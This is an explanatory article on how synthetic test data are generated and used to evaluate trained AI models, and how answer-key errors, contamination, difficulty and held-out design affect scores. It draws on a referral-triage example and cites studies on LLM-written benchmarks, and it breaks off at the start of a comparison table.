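# Synthetic Data for Evaluating Trained AI Models

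## What synthetic test data are and what they are used for

Synthetic test data are inputs, tasks or whole environments that people generate, rather than collect from the world, to evaluate a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Examples include an invented letter from a family doctor to a hospital clinic, used to test whether a model sorts it into the right urgency category, and a street photograph with computer-generated fog. Testers use such data when real cases are scarce, private or already in the model's training data, or when they want conditions that rarely occur in real cases.

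Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, a primer for the Royal Society, found no widely accepted definition of the term. They proposed a broad one, which covers any data that a purpose-built model or algorithm generates for a data science task. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in *Synthetic data*, counts only the output of a model that has learned to reproduce the patterns of a real dataset. Kasmire and Magder, in *Not real*, include any data that someone generated instead of observing, even data they imagined. This last definition is the most useful for testing, because medical researchers often test models on cases that a doctor made up. Such cases raise the same doubts as machine-made ones about whether they resemble the cases the model will be used on and whether their answers are right.

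### The parts of a test

In most health systems, a specialist clinic sees patients only on referral, and someone at the clinic reads each referral letter and decides how long the patient can safely wait. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, a survey of attempts to automate this triage, describes the manual process as slow and says its results can vary with the reader's judgement. Suppose a hospital has a language model that reads each letter and assigns it one of five categories, from "emergency" (within a day) to "routine" (within twelve months). Roberts (2026) used this scale in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*.

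This is a trained model: its parameters no longer change, and a tester can treat it as a function f that takes an input x, the letter, and returns an output f(x), the category. The usual way to assess it is a held-out test set, a collection of cases that the developers kept out of training so that a good result cannot come from memory. Each case is a test item, which means one input together with the answer or criterion by which the tester scores the response. The answer key is the full set of answers or scoring rules that the test treats as correct. With N items, inputs x₁ to x_N and answers y₁ to y_N, the score is usually an average:

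A = (1/N) · Σ M(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here M is a scoring rule, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

The answer key needs as much scrutiny as the model. In Roberts's study, a rheumatologist wrote 20 referrals and four rheumatologists independently sorted them into triage categories. All four chose the same category in only half the cases, though their choices were within one category of each other in 90%. For eight cases, the final key accepted either of two adjacent categories. The best of 23 language models matched the key on 18 of the 20 cases. Because the key came from a panel whose members disagreed among themselves, a model that matched it on all 20 would not obviously triage more safely than one that matched it on 18.

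Prose responses can't be scored with a simple match, so testers often use a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and applies a scoring guide. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to check judge models against human ratings on a representative sample. This advice is sound because judge models can disagree with each other. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), two judge models mapped free-text medical advice onto a four-step urgency scale and disagreed on 11.5% of the answers.

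Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, describe two standard forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same, as when the clinic starts to serve an older town. In label shift, the proportions of the answers change but the letters within each category look the same, as when emergencies double during an epidemic. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A single item is valid if it meets its specification and has a correct answer.

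### Why real cases run short

Some hospitals have many real cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) tested seven language models on 39,375 emergency patients. But a large total does not help when the cases of interest are rare. A clinic may rarely see an inflamed artery that threatens a patient's sight, but it must not miss one. Small groups of patients pose the same problem. If a test set contains 12 letters about pregnant women, one changed answer shifts the model's accuracy for that group by about eight percentage points. Van Breugel and colleagues try to make such estimates more reliable by using generated cases.

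The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI*, also lists cost, safety limits on what can be done to patients, and privacy restrictions as obstacles to obtaining medical data. Privacy restrictions can make even existing data unavailable. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that access to MIMIC-IV-ED, a large collection of records from real emergency visits, is controlled, and that it contains terse clinical notes, whereas a test of patient messages would need the patients' own words.

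Public tests have a different defect, called contamination. Once a test is on the internet, its items or close copies of them may enter the training data of later models. If they do, the test measures memory instead of skill. According to *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, by PYMNTS, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has responded with an evaluation programme that uses blind test data, so that models cannot see the items in advance. Newly generated items also prevent contamination, at least until someone publishes them.

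### Five kinds of generator

The generator is whatever produces the test data. For a tester, generators differ mainly in where the correct answer comes from.

The simplest generator is a rule or template. A program randomly fills in the blanks in a template such as "patient aged __, swollen knee for __ days, temperature __". The answer comes from a rule that the tester wrote beforehand, such as that a hot, swollen joint with fever is an emergency. The program can label a million letters without a doctor, but it will mislabel every letter for which the rule is wrong. *IyàwóBench* (2026) used a more elaborate program to generate its 200 feverish patients, each with vital signs, symptoms and a malaria test result, from the statistics of 1,200 real visits to Nigerian health centres, without using any individual's record.

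Edits start from an existing item, usually a real one. A tester changes the patient's name in a letter, or blurs a photograph, and keeps the original answer, assuming the edit does not affect it. This assumption can be wrong without the tester noticing. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 clinical cases in a patient's voice, with instructions not to add or remove facts. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals and judged that eight had changed the urgency or the content, including one that had added the phrase "I don't have labs". The researchers replaced all eight.

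A statistical generative model learns from real records how their features occur together and then draws new records. If the hospital has a table of referrals with columns for age, blood results and urgency, the generator learns the joint distribution p(X, Y) of cases X and answers Y, so each new row includes an answer. Van Breugel and colleagues do this with CTGAN, a neural network for tabular data. No doctor has assessed the new patient, so the answer is right only to the extent that the generator has captured how age and blood results relate to urgency.

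Language models can write the free text that such tables lack. Often the tester chooses the answer first and asks for a letter to match, such as a referral for a suspected joint infection that belongs under "emergency". The main risk is that the letter does not fit the answer. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* takes a similar approach. GPT-4 wrote complaints in the style of patients, and the answers came from the original triage labels, reduced to urgent and non-urgent. Alternatively, the language model can supply an answer along with the letter, or an expert can label the finished text.

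Simulators compute how a system behaves or what an instrument records. FDA researchers build digital models of the breast and the X-ray machine, and use the resulting images to assess mammography software. The correct answer comes from the state of the simulation, because the program placed the tumour itself. In the referral example, the model would make appointments in a simulated booking system, and the final calendar would show whether the urgent patients had got the early slots. Jordon and colleagues trace computer-generated data back to the Monte Carlo simulations of Ulam and von Neumann in the 1940s, and say this built-in "ground truth" is one reason such data are widely used in research. They also warn that a simulator with no real data behind it is limited to its own settings and gives no reliable basis for statistical conclusions about the world.

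A doctor who writes cases by hand takes the place of the generator. The answer to each case then comes from the doctor or, as in Roberts's study, from a panel.

### The jobs, and what a score means in each

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) distinguishes training data, which are used to improve a model's performance, from test data, which are used to measure it accurately. Testers measure performance for several purposes, and a score of 80% means something different for each, so they have to decide what a generated test set is for.

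The hospital's manager wants an estimate of performance: what share of next year's letters will the model sort correctly? A score estimates that share only if the test contains each kind of letter in the proportion in which the clinic receives it. If a kind k makes up a share πₖ of the letters and the model is right on a fraction aₖ of them, its overall accuracy is

A = Σ πₖ · aₖ

If a model is right on 95% of routine letters and 60% of urgent ones, its accuracy in a clinic where one letter in ten is urgent is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60, or 91.5%. The same model scores 77.5% on a test set where half the letters are urgent.

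Besides appearing in the right proportions, the generated letters of each kind must be about as hard as the real ones. Fraile Navarro and colleagues object that the patient messages in a well-known test are more clinically precise than any patient's would be, giving exact durations and the number of times an inhaler was used. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) formally analyzes how to estimate a model's true error when the real test set is small and fixed. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A manager needs to know the generalized accuracy for the letters that will actually arrive.

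A study in *Nature Medicine* by Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro and colleagues traced this figure to 33 errors in 64 responses. The prompts were 16 variants of each of four invented cases, which involved either asthma attacks or a diabetic crisis. The chatbot made one error on the unvaried versions of the four cases. The 51.6% figure may well be right for those 64 prompts, but it is not an estimate of how often the chatbot misjudges its users' emergencies, which are far more varied.

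An average score also hides the direction of a model's errors. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a neural classifier reached 96.4% accuracy on synthetic complaints but caught only 59.4% of the urgent cases, a measure called recall. A much simpler statistical model had 81.0% accuracy and 87.3% recall. The less accurate model is arguably better for a filter that must not miss emergencies. The direction of error is also easy to confuse. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 100 hypothetical eye referrals and found exact agreement with two surgeons in 24–41% of cases. It reports an under-triage rate of 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but also reports that the model recognised only 52.1% of the urgent referrals. The paper's other figures imply that about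 70 of the 100 referrals were urgent, so the model must have rated some 34 of them too low. Perhaps the paper has swapped under-triage and over-triage. It calls for a test on real referrals before clinical use.

A robustness check tests whether the output stays correct when the tester changes the input in a known way. The tester might send the same letter under a man's name and a woman's, and the score is the share of variants on which the model is correct. The score measures correctness because a model that marked every letter "urgent" would be perfectly consistent. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran two of the emergency cases in 16 variants each, which differed in the patient's race and gender and in two other contextual details. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 variants of the asthma case and 9 of 16 variants of the diabetic case. These results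 measure sensitivity only to particular changes in particular cases, so a model could do well on them and still sort most other letters badly.

A search for failures deliberately departs from the real mix of cases. The usual method is the stress test, which over-represents hard, rare or extreme conditions. For example, the 50 invented emergencies in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) included borderline cases and atypical ones with misleading cues. *Can You Rely on Your Model?*, the appendix to the work of van Breugel and colleagues, expresses the difference between estimating performance and finding failures in terms of A(f; D), the score of model f on data D. Estimation requires generated data for which A(f; D_generated) is close to the score on real data, whereas a search for failures looks for the conditions s that make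 A(f; D_generated(s)) as low as possible.

A 40% failure rate on a stress test is therefore little evidence of how often the model will fail in the clinic. The test is useful for the failures it finds. If a test item is valid, a single failure on it proves that the model can fail in that way. Jordon and colleagues similarly note that data generated for ordinary software testing must be possible but need not occur with realistic frequency. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) compared two emergency triage tools for patients and used separate tests for different purposes: a set of 40 cases across all five urgency levels, a classification analysis of 10,030 cases, and simulations of rare diseases and conditions that a tool must not miss.

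A capability probe isolates one skill and measures whether a model has it, and up to what difficulty. Sorting referrals, for example, requires several skills, including working out how long a symptom has lasted from scattered dates. To test that skill, a template can generate letters with two, five or fifty dated events, along with the correct duration for each. The letters need not be realistic, so they can contain more events than any doctor would include. The score is the number of events at which the model's accuracy drops sharply. It applies to real referrals only to the extent that they require that skill.

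It is difficult to test one skill without also testing others. The International Network recommends that evaluators measure the components of a skill separately, or at least design the test so that they do not distort the result. The required answer format can cause such distortion. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five models the same asthma case and varied only how they had to reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter from A to D, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Across a wider set of 60 cases, however, free-text answers to messages in a patient's voice scored lower than forced letter choices on the same messages, at 78.7% against 84.4%. Neither format is neutral, so testers who want to measure clinical judgement have to vary the format as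 well as the case.

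## Why good training data can make a bad test

A developer who generates training data to improve a model can train on the data, measure the result on real cases and keep the data if accuracy rises, without asking whether every item was right. A tester wants an accurate measurement, even if it shows that the model is poor, but has no such outside check because the measurement itself relies on the generated data.

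Gill, Ravichander and Marasović claim in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) that imperfect synthetic data may improve training but is "unacceptable for benchmarking". They state this as a premise and do not test it. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because human-written tests also contain errors. A more defensible version is that training can tolerate some faults that would directly distort a test score.

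A training set can contain a lot of synthetic data and still work well. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) trained models on eight datasets to verify facts and answer questions. They kept the amount of training data fixed and gradually replaced human-written examples with ones from GPT-3.5. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced up to 90% of the examples, but much more when they replaced the last 10%. Including 125 human-written examples among 5,000 reliably improved the models. On one dataset, 200 extra human examples helped more than 17,000 extra synthetic ones did.

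The best proportion seems to be lower in pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a large body of general text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found the best results with about 30% synthetic text when that text was rephrased web writing, and often with less than 5% when it was textbook-style and the models were small. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share rose from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to about 25% for one with 6 billion. These results don't point to a general limit. They also don't measure how many errors training can tolerate, because synthetic text can be free of errors.

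### Wrong answers

The effect of errors is easiest to see in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program compares a model's final answer to each problem with a stored one and training reinforces the attempts that match. If the stored answer is wrong, training reinforces a mistake. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model with increasing shares of wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all were wrong.

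Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found more tolerance for wrong answers in training data. In most of their settings, models trained with up to 30% wrong answers did about as well as those trained on clean data. Some combinations of model and subject tolerated 70%, while others got worse at 50%. The false labels were the model's own most frequent wrong answers, so a checker that marked some correct answers as wrong could have made the damage look milder.

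Zhu and Kang say that correct answers marked as wrong misled earlier researchers, who had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answers. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker did not recognise a correct answer in a different format. After they removed 16.4% of the dataset, a model trained on the remainder did 9% worse on a standard mathematics test than one trained on clean data.

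Training can tolerate random errors because a model learns from many similar examples. If a tenth of the letters about hot, swollen joints with fever are accidentally labelled "routine", most are still labelled "emergency", so the model will tend to learn that label. A test scores each letter separately, so a model that has learned the right answer loses a mark on every mislabelled letter.

Suppose the referral test has only two answers, urgent and not urgent, and a random 10% of the key is wrong. A model with true accuracy a gains a mark when it and the key are both right, or when both are wrong:

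A_measured = 0.9 · a + 0.1 · (1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8 · a

A perfect model scores 90%. Models with true accuracies of 98% and 96% score 88.4% and 86.8%, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.6. Chance variation also increases, because a score nearer 50% varies more from sample to sample. If each model sorts its own independent sample of letters, the number n that each must sort before a tester can tell them apart is proportional to

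n ∝ [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the measured accuracies. The right-hand side is 145 with a clean key and about 848 with the faulty one, nearly six times as much. By the usual standard (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), each model would have to sort about 6,660 letters instead of 1,140. The penalty is much smaller if both models sort the same letters. A wrong key then affects the comparison only where the models disagree, and the number of letters needed grows by a factor of about 1/0.8², or 1.6.

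A tester who knows the error rate can recover the true average by solving the equation for a, but this does not help anyone study the model's failures. On 1,000 letters, the test would record 116 errors for the 98% model, and 98 of those would be correct answers marked wrong. It would also miss two of the model's 20 real errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that label errors were hiding real failures in this way. They revised examples from 15 popular tests to remove errors and ambiguity, and leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems.

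A test with a modest number of errors can still rank models in the same order as a corrected one. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten well-known test sets. Correcting or removing the wrong labels in two of them, the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, did not change the order of the models.

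Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a template's rule counts the absence of fever as reassuring, so every letter about an infected joint in a patient whose medicines suppress fever is wrongly labelled "not urgent". If these letters make up a tenth of the test, a model that is right on 98% of every kind of letter scores 88.4%. A second model that makes the same mistake as the rule, but is right on 98% of the other letters, scores 98.2%, even though its true accuracy is only 88.2%. More letters from the same template would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

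Training on such a rule would also do harm, since the model would learn it. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 training examples for turning questions into database queries and found human errors in 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. A developer can discover this damage by testing on sound, independent data, but a systematic error in the test itself will go unnoticed until someone checks the answer key.

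### Realism, difficulty and variety

Training tasks don't have to resemble anything a user would ask for. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 generated environments, each a type of problem with an automatic checker, as "pedagogical tools". One example is sorting a list of numbers, which an ordinary program does faster and more reliably than a language model. Training on this is worthwhile if it improves the model's reasoning on other tasks. As a test, it measures only whether the model can sort a list, and the tester needs further evidence to claim anything broader.

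Like designers of stress tests, developers can over-represent rare cases in training data. They might include hundreds of letters about an inflamed artery so that the model learns to recognise the condition. The model may be weak on the condition if the training data omits it, but a test can only reveal that weakness if it includes the condition.

Good training problems are usually neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained. Rahman and colleagues had each model attempt every problem 16 times and kept those it solved at least once but not every time, because problems a model always or never solves give this kind of training nothing to reinforce. If testers chose items this way, each model would sit a different exam, and a weak model and a strong one could both score near the middle. Rahman and colleagues did choose some of their science test items by difficulty, keeping only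 problems that two of the starting models had each solved once in 16 attempts. This leaves plenty of room to show improvement, but the score does not estimate accuracy on science problems in general.

Too little variety makes a test look more precise than it is. Imagine 1,000 letters from ten templates, 100 from each. If a model tends to get all the letters from one template right or wrong together, the extra letters add little information. With m letters per template and a correlation ρ between their results, N letters carry about as much information as

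N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 letters are worth about 20. Repetition can also limit what a model learns, but a developer will see the effect in the model's results on other data.

Training data can come from the model being developed, or from a closely related one, as long as they improve the model. This is a problem for a test because a model may have an advantage on items it wrote or scored itself. A developer can also publish training data without making them less useful to the model, but publishing a test risks contamination, where test items end up in training data.

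### One generator for both uses

These differences matter most when training and test data come from the same program. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 problem generators, each with an automatic checker, covering subjects such as algebra, logic and games. Users can adjust the difficulty, structure and wording of the problems. The library is meant for reinforcement learning, but researchers also use it for testing and must then decide what to withhold from training.

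The simplest choice is to withhold some random seeds from training. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, so a new seed normally produces a new problem. Stojanovski and colleagues say that no two generated problems are identical, which would rule out memorisation. This can be true only if the number of possible problems is extremely large. The referral template has blanks for age, days of swelling and temperature. With 80 ages, 30 durations and 41 temperatures, it can produce 98,400 different letters. If a developer draws 50,000 training letters at random, a new test letter has about a 40% chance (1 − e^(−50,000/98,400)) of already being among them, even if no seed is used twice.

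Some designers take precautions against this. *TuringSpace* (2026), which generates interactive puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots, uses separate seeds and different pools of material for its training and test puzzles. It then discards any training puzzle whose spatial layout matches that of a test puzzle. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that try to improve themselves, also uses separate seeds and searches for duplicates.

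If a model succeeds on problems generated from new seeds, after duplicates are removed, it has not merely memorised particular items. Memorisation is worth checking for even when the training set is large. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) cites earlier results on CoinRun, a video game with generated levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially better on those levels than on new ones, and a gap was still visible at 16,000. But new seeds don't change the structure of the problems, so a model can still succeed by learning patterns specific to the generator.

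Withholding difficulty levels tests whether a method works beyond the range the model was trained on. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a model on 13 types of problem from Reasoning Gym and tested it on the hardest level of each. It also tested the model on ten types absent from training. This separates training and test data in a different way, since a model that handles longer equations well might still be unable to solve a logic puzzle.

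Pang and Wang (2026) show in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* how much a test result can depend on the choice of test problems. They trained a model to work backwards through small text-processing functions. Given a function's code and its output, the model had to find two inputs that would produce that output. They used 18 functions for training and six others for testing. Accuracy on the test functions was about 90% with outputs of the usual length, and it stayed above 80% when the model had to find three to six inputs instead of two. Accuracy fell to 6% in another set of tests, where the functions changed the length of the text, which no training function had done.

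The model's written reasoning offers an explanation. The model worked backwards through the code in 85% of its answers to the ordinary problems, according to a judge model, but in fewer than half on the three harder sets, where it often tried one combination of digits after another. If Pang and Wang had withheld only individual functions, they could truthfully have reported 90% accuracy on unseen tasks. Whether a task counts as new depends on how the designer grouped the tasks, so a report of a "held-out" score needs to describe what was withheld.

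Withholding a whole family of tasks gives stronger evidence that a skill transfers. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on several tasks from one subject and tested it on another from the same subject. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% on the withheld algebra task and from zero to 3.3% on the withheld games task. Each test had only 50 problems, so the games gain was fewer than two problems per run. In a separate experiment, training on algorithmic problems raised algebra accuracy from 23.8% to 52.9%.

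All these tasks still come from one library with similar checkers, so some of the gain may come from learning how to present an answer. Tests from outside the library avoid this problem. After training on the library's mathematics problems, a Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, while a Llama model gained 1.1. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, both gained 0.5 points, well within the margin of error. The training taught something that transfers to other tests, but how much depends heavily on the model and the test.

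A test can also influence training without any of its items leaking. If developers keep only the generators that raise the test score, they gradually fit their training data to the test. *Reasoning Core* (2026) guards against this by dividing an existing collection of tasks in two. It uses the language tasks to guide development choices and reserves the algorithmic tasks, which are closer to what its generators produce, for the final test.

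### Contamination and fresh items

A generated test can leak even if nobody copies its items word for word. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model reword the items of well-known tests and then trained small models on the reworded items. For example, the new version of a problem about how much a woman earns from her ducks' eggs kept the numbers but changed the phrasing. After training on such copies, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters improved from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. The usual filter, which searches training data for runs of words that also occur in the test, did not detect the copies.

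Synthetic training data can accidentally contain rephrased test items. Yang and colleagues found some from HumanEval, a programming test, in a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated. A developer may therefore train a new model on parts of a test without ever downloading it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, use a broader definition, counting a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, and found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

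Fresh items are the obvious remedy, and Yang and colleagues recommend exams that testers use only once. Zhu and Kang included mathematics competitions from after the last update of their starting model, which could not have seen those problems. A generator makes the comparison easier, since a tester can produce new items with the same settings as the old ones and calculate

Δ = A(f; D_old) − A(f; D_fresh)

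If the new items are equally hard, a difference too large for chance suggests that the model remembers some of the old ones.

A near-zero difference between a model's scores on duplicated and untouched test items does not prove that the test is clean. Spiesberger and colleagues divided MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, into two halves of 125 items and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about the same as on the duplicated items. Because both scores rose by about 20 points, comparing the halves would have shown almost no difference. With four duplicates per test item in every 10,000 examples, the rate they estimate for real training data, accuracy on the untouched half was still 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. The effect varies by test. Duplicates with altered wording barely helped on a set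 of logic puzzles, and one combination of changes made the model worse.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control test, which measures a similar skill with differently constructed items. If the score rises on the main test but not on the control, the model has probably learned the test's pattern rather than the wider skill. The control for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles, and accuracy on them hardly changed. But Olmo 3 scored only 28% on these puzzles, against about 24% for guessing, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement. For MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised the control score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning the wider skill.

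It is debatable whether learning a test's pattern is a fault. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers may want to include every common task in training. If a clinic's real letters closely resemble the generator's, a model that has learned the generator's patterns may work well there. But its score is misleading as evidence of skill on other kinds of letter. For the narrower question of what a model has memorised, researchers can plant random data in its training set.

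### Testing the data instead of the model

Researchers sometimes use a model to judge synthetic data, which is easily confused with using synthetic data to judge a model. In the method called "train on synthetic, test on real", they train one model on synthetic data and another on real data, then compare the two models' performance on real cases. A small difference means the synthetic data are nearly as good for training as the real data.

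Ashok and May's experiment has this design, since they always tested on human-written items. They point out that these items came from the same collections as the human-written training examples. This may have favoured models trained on those examples, because they could learn a collection's style from them.

The reverse method, "train on real, test on synthetic", calculates A(f_R; D_synthetic). A high score suggests that the synthetic cases and their labels follow patterns found in real data, but it can also mean that the generator produced only easy, typical cases. A low score is just as ambiguous because the labels may be wrong, the inputs unrealistic, or the cases unusually hard.

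When a hospital uses generated letters to test a model trained on real ones, it does the same calculation as researchers using the reverse method. The researchers trust the model and use the score to judge the data. The hospital uses the score to judge the model, which means trusting the data instead. A single score cannot support both conclusions, so the hospital needs separate evidence that its generated letters are sound.

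Synthetic data can succeed at "train on synthetic, test on real" and still make a bad test. For example, a generator might write only clear-cut letters, half of them obvious emergencies and half obviously routine. A model trained on these letters might learn the distinction and sort real letters well. But if the same letters were used as a test, both this model and a much weaker one would get nearly full marks. Gill and colleagues found a similar weakness in questions written by a language model, which were often valid but easier for the tested models than the human-written originals. A more relevant check is to give several models of different ability both the generated test and a set of real cases, and see whether the two sets of scores, or at least the rankings, agree.

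## Having a language model write the test questions, and checking them

A language model can write hundreds of test questions in an afternoon. Deciding which are fit to use takes longer, and people still have to do much of that work. In the usual procedure, called generate-and-filter, the model writes more questions than the tester needs, and the tester discards those that fail a series of checks. Gill and colleagues used this procedure to rebuild parts of two tests that people had written carefully, then gave both versions to the same models.

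### From a specification to a finished test

The tester first specifies the skill to test and what makes an item valid. The two original tests, CondaQA and DROP, consist of questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation. In one passage, a college song "is rarely heard today", and the question is whether the composer's estate would now earn much in royalties if he had copyrighted it. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, with questions that require counting, comparison or arithmetic.

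Both tests also contain edited items, which make it harder to succeed by guessing. Each CondaQA passage comes in four versions: the original, a paraphrase (the song is "seldom heard"), a scope edit, which changes what the negation applies to (the song is popular now but was rarely heard in the composer's time), and an affirmative edit, which removes the negation (the song is still in use). A model gets credit for consistency only if it answers the same question correctly for every version. In DROP, a compositional edit adds a step to the question, and a temporal edit changes the order of events.

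Instructions written for people may not work as a prompt. When Gill and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions that CondaQA's crowdworkers had received, 3 of the 16 questions they checked were valid. They then had the model work in steps, identifying what the passage negated, reversing it, considering what followed from the negation and finally writing a question. This produced 6 valid questions out of 16.

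The next step is to generate more questions than needed and filter them. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed every filter. Each filter was another language model call that checked one requirement, such as whether the question avoided restating the negation. With the filters, 13 of 16 questions were valid.

If a share v of the candidates is valid, and the filters accept a valid item with probability s and an invalid one with probability f, the share of valid items among those accepted is

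v′ = v · s / (v · s + (1 − v) · f)

Only the ratio of s to f matters, so a filter can reject most of the valid items and still be useful, as long as it rejects a larger share of the invalid ones. In a larger sample, 72.8% of the filtered CondaQA questions were valid. If 37.5% were valid before filtering, the filters accepted valid questions at about 4.5 times the rate of invalid ones.

The larger sample matters because results on 16 items are unreliable. The final prompt for DROP questions scored 16 out of 16, but 88.7% on the larger sample. For compositional edits, the score fell from 13 out of 16 to 65.0%. Some of this is chance, but a tester who tries several prompts on a few items and keeps the best will also tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Improvements may not carry over between tests. Adding examples of the kinds of reasoning required raised the number of valid DROP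 questions from 7 to 12 out of 16, but a similar change to the CondaQA prompt cut the number of valid items from 13 to 6.

The tester needs answers from a source other than the model that wrote the questions. Gill and colleagues paid 59 crowdworkers to answer the generated questions, with three people answering each one, and kept a question only if at least two of them agreed. This agreement rule also removes many ambiguous questions. Generating the questions was cheap, but the 1,242 answers cost $1,744.

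The tester then measures difficulty by running several models on the questions. If they all score close to 100%, the test is too easy to show which is better. If the tester then keeps only the questions that a strong model fails, a larger share of the remaining questions will have wrong answers in the key, because many of the model's apparent failures are correct answers marked wrong. People therefore have to check the hard questions again.

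The last step is to compare the items with human-written ones for the same skill, if any exist. Without this comparison, a tester can say that the items meet the specification but not whether the specification captures what made the human test useful.

Other methods reorder or replace some of these steps. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, which first has the model list attributes of a good test item, such as its topic, with several possible values for each. A random combination of values then guides each new item, so that the items vary. BenchMaker also raises the difficulty during generation and has the model correct its own answers step by step. Self-correction is cheaper than paying people to do it, but it leaves the answer key dependent on the model that wrote the questions.

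### Items that nobody checked

Some published tests skip the human check. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects tests in Icelandic, a language with relatively little text for models to learn from. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled samples from 12 tests as valid, flawed or seriously flawed.

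Two of the tests consist of questions and answers that a language model wrote from Icelandic Wikipedia articles. People checked and corrected GPT-4o's output for IcelandicQA. Nobody checked Gemini 1.5 Pro's output for MultiWikiQA-IS, and fewer than half of the 250 sampled items were valid. In one item, the article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal, and the question is which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. No Sigurjón appears in the article, and the listed answer is Salvör's parents. IcelandicQA was much better, though it also contained errors. The two tests came from different models, so human correction may not explain the whole difference.

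MultiWikiQA had crowdworkers rate 150 Icelandic items for fluency only, and the average was about 2.68 out of 3. The raters were told to ignore whether a question was answerable, so a fluent question could score well even if it had nothing to do with its article.

Machine translation, another cheap way to make a test, did worse. None of the 250 sampled items from the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was valid. The sample from the Icelandic WinoGrande, which people translated and adapted, contained no seriously flawed items. But human involvement doesn't guarantee valid items. Belebele's developers say that fluent speakers translated it without machine help, yet in one Icelandic item the correct answer, the country Turkey, was translated as the bird.

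These percentages count items as flawed for spelling or grammar mistakes, even though a model may well answer such items correctly, so they are not error rates for the answer keys. The raters also knew which tests were synthetic or machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. They did not measure whether the flaws changed any model's rank.

### Valid but easier

Gill and colleagues checked their items, and most met the specification. For the larger samples, the table gives the share of items that one member of the team judged valid. It also gives the results of a separate study, in which 16 language-processing researchers judged generated and human-written items side by side.

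| Item type | Generated, larger sample | Generated, researchers' verdict | Human-written, researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
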